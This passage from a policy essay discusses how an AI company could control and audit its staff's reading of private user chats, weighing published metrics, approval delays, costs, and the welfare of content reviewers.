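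The auditors also read private chats, so they should be assigned specific cases and have their access logged. An outside firm could test them by staging improper readings of invented conversations. If the auditors caught 14 of 20, the company could estimate that they catch about 70% of that kind of snooping. It still wouldn't know how often they catch kinds the firm hadn't thought of, but hospitals rarely have even that estimate.

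### Figures that a company could publish

| Figure | What it could help outsiders judge | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that staff opened, by reason | How much private reading goes on | A fall could come from better software or from neglected flags |
| Overrides, as a share of cases | Whether the normal rules fit the work | Very wide normal access also gives a low number |
| Readings without a matching case, and how many stayed unexplained | Whether staff can get around the queue | Tools that create no log entry are missing |
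| Confirmed misuse, with the number of users affected | Whether the checks find anything | A careless company may report zero |
| Time from misuse to detection, as a median and a maximum | How long snooping can continue | Undetected cases are missing |

Outsiders would need all five together, plus the results of the staged tests. Zero confirmed cases would be fairly reassuring if the company's auditors had caught 18 of 20 staged cases, but not if the company had run no staged tests.

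OpenAI could publish such figures in its planned Community Safety Report. It would need to give more detail than it did for police referrals, where it published a count with no breakdown, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) pointed out.

### Would approvals cause delay?

Requiring approval for each request would cause some delays, as cloud companies admit. Google Cloud lets business customers approve or refuse each request by its staff to open their data. Its *Overview of Access Approval* warns that the time a customer takes to answer adds to the support time, and advises caution for services that need a rapid response. In urgent outages, the system may approve a request automatically and log that it did so.

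Microsoft has a similar service, Customer Lockbox. A request to open Microsoft 365 data expires if the customer doesn't approve it within 12 hours, according to Microsoft, while a request for Azure cloud data can wait four days. Waits like these may be acceptable for a software fault, but not for a threat to attack someone tonight. Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that in emergencies and for legal demands, Microsoft staff may get access to Azure data without sending the customer a request.

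In safety review, a colleague has to give the approval, since asking a suspect for permission would defeat the purpose. If a team handled 1,000 cases a day, needed earlier chats in 200 of them and spent two minutes on each approval, the approvals would take under seven hours a day, or about one extra employee's time. The existing backlog may be a bigger cause of delay. The Pulitzer Center describes a tiny group at OpenAI that had to review millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing content.

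### What would it cost?

No one has published a figure for what this design would cost an AI company. Google acknowledges in its guide that software to verify reasons for access takes extra effort to build and may force support staff to change how they work.

The cost would depend heavily on whether the company's systems are already linked. *How should we control access to user data?* describes a company that receives user requests in one system and approves access in another. Staff have to connect the reasons for access by hand, and someone later reviews them by hand. An AI company with separate tools for flags, cases and chats would have the same problem until it linked them. A small company might reasonably start with assigned cases and a complete log, and later add software that picks out relevant chats.

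### Surveillance and distress among reviewers

Reviewers could fairly object that their employer would be watching everything they do. *Behind the screen*, from the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), lists algorithmic monitoring among the conditions that can add to stress and burnout in online content moderators. In a study by Abdelkadir and colleagues, one moderator said he had to keep refreshing an empty queue after finishing his videos, because managers sent warning letters to people whose measured activity fell too low.

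That employer was measuring how busy people looked. An access log needs to show which chats someone opened and under which case, but it doesn't need to rank reviewers by speed. The company should bar managers from using the log for productivity targets, because a target for cases per hour would discourage reviewers from requesting context or handing back a case about someone they knew. It should also let reviewers see their own entries and answer questions about them.

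The material itself is a serious burden on reviewers. Of the 134 African moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed, 55% had severe or moderate-to-severe psychological distress. They were recruited through moderators' online groups, which may have attracted people with bad experiences, and nearly all had worked on Facebook, Instagram or TikTok content. Reading chats could be easier or harder than watching violent videos, and there appears to be no comparable survey of chat reviewers.

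It is unclear how much limiting exposure would help. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, moderators who spent more hours a day on distressing content didn't have significantly worse symptoms of depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but those who rated their workplace culture as poorer had more depression. Abdelkadir and colleagues, however, found more distress among people who were exposed more often. Both studies relied mainly on questionnaires, which can overstate illness. Among 19 American moderators, five had probable PTSD according to questionnaires, but clinicians who interviewed them found it in one.

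UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* calls for strict time limits on harmful content and an end to unrealistic quotas. The moderators in Africa also asked for software that sorts disturbing material by type and warns them what is coming. A case queue could easily do this, because the classifier has already labeled each flag. Blurring part of an image was less popular because moderators said it made them miss violations. Hiding parts of a chat could likewise make a reviewer miss the line that shows the text is part of a novel.

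Privacy rules could make the distress worse if they forbid reviewers to talk about their work. Gauthier and colleagues found that moderators who had discussed the job with fewer people tended to have more severe symptoms, although severe symptoms may also lead people to withdraw. The African moderators had counselors at work, but all those interviewed doubted the sessions were confidential, and some said what they told a counselor had reached their managers. An AI company should pay for outside therapists and let reviewers discuss cases with them, leaving out details that identify the user.

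Reviewers should also be able to refuse a case they find unbearable. A snoop could abuse this by refusing cases until an interesting one arrived, so before a reviewer accepts a case, the system should show only the type of material and nothing about the user.
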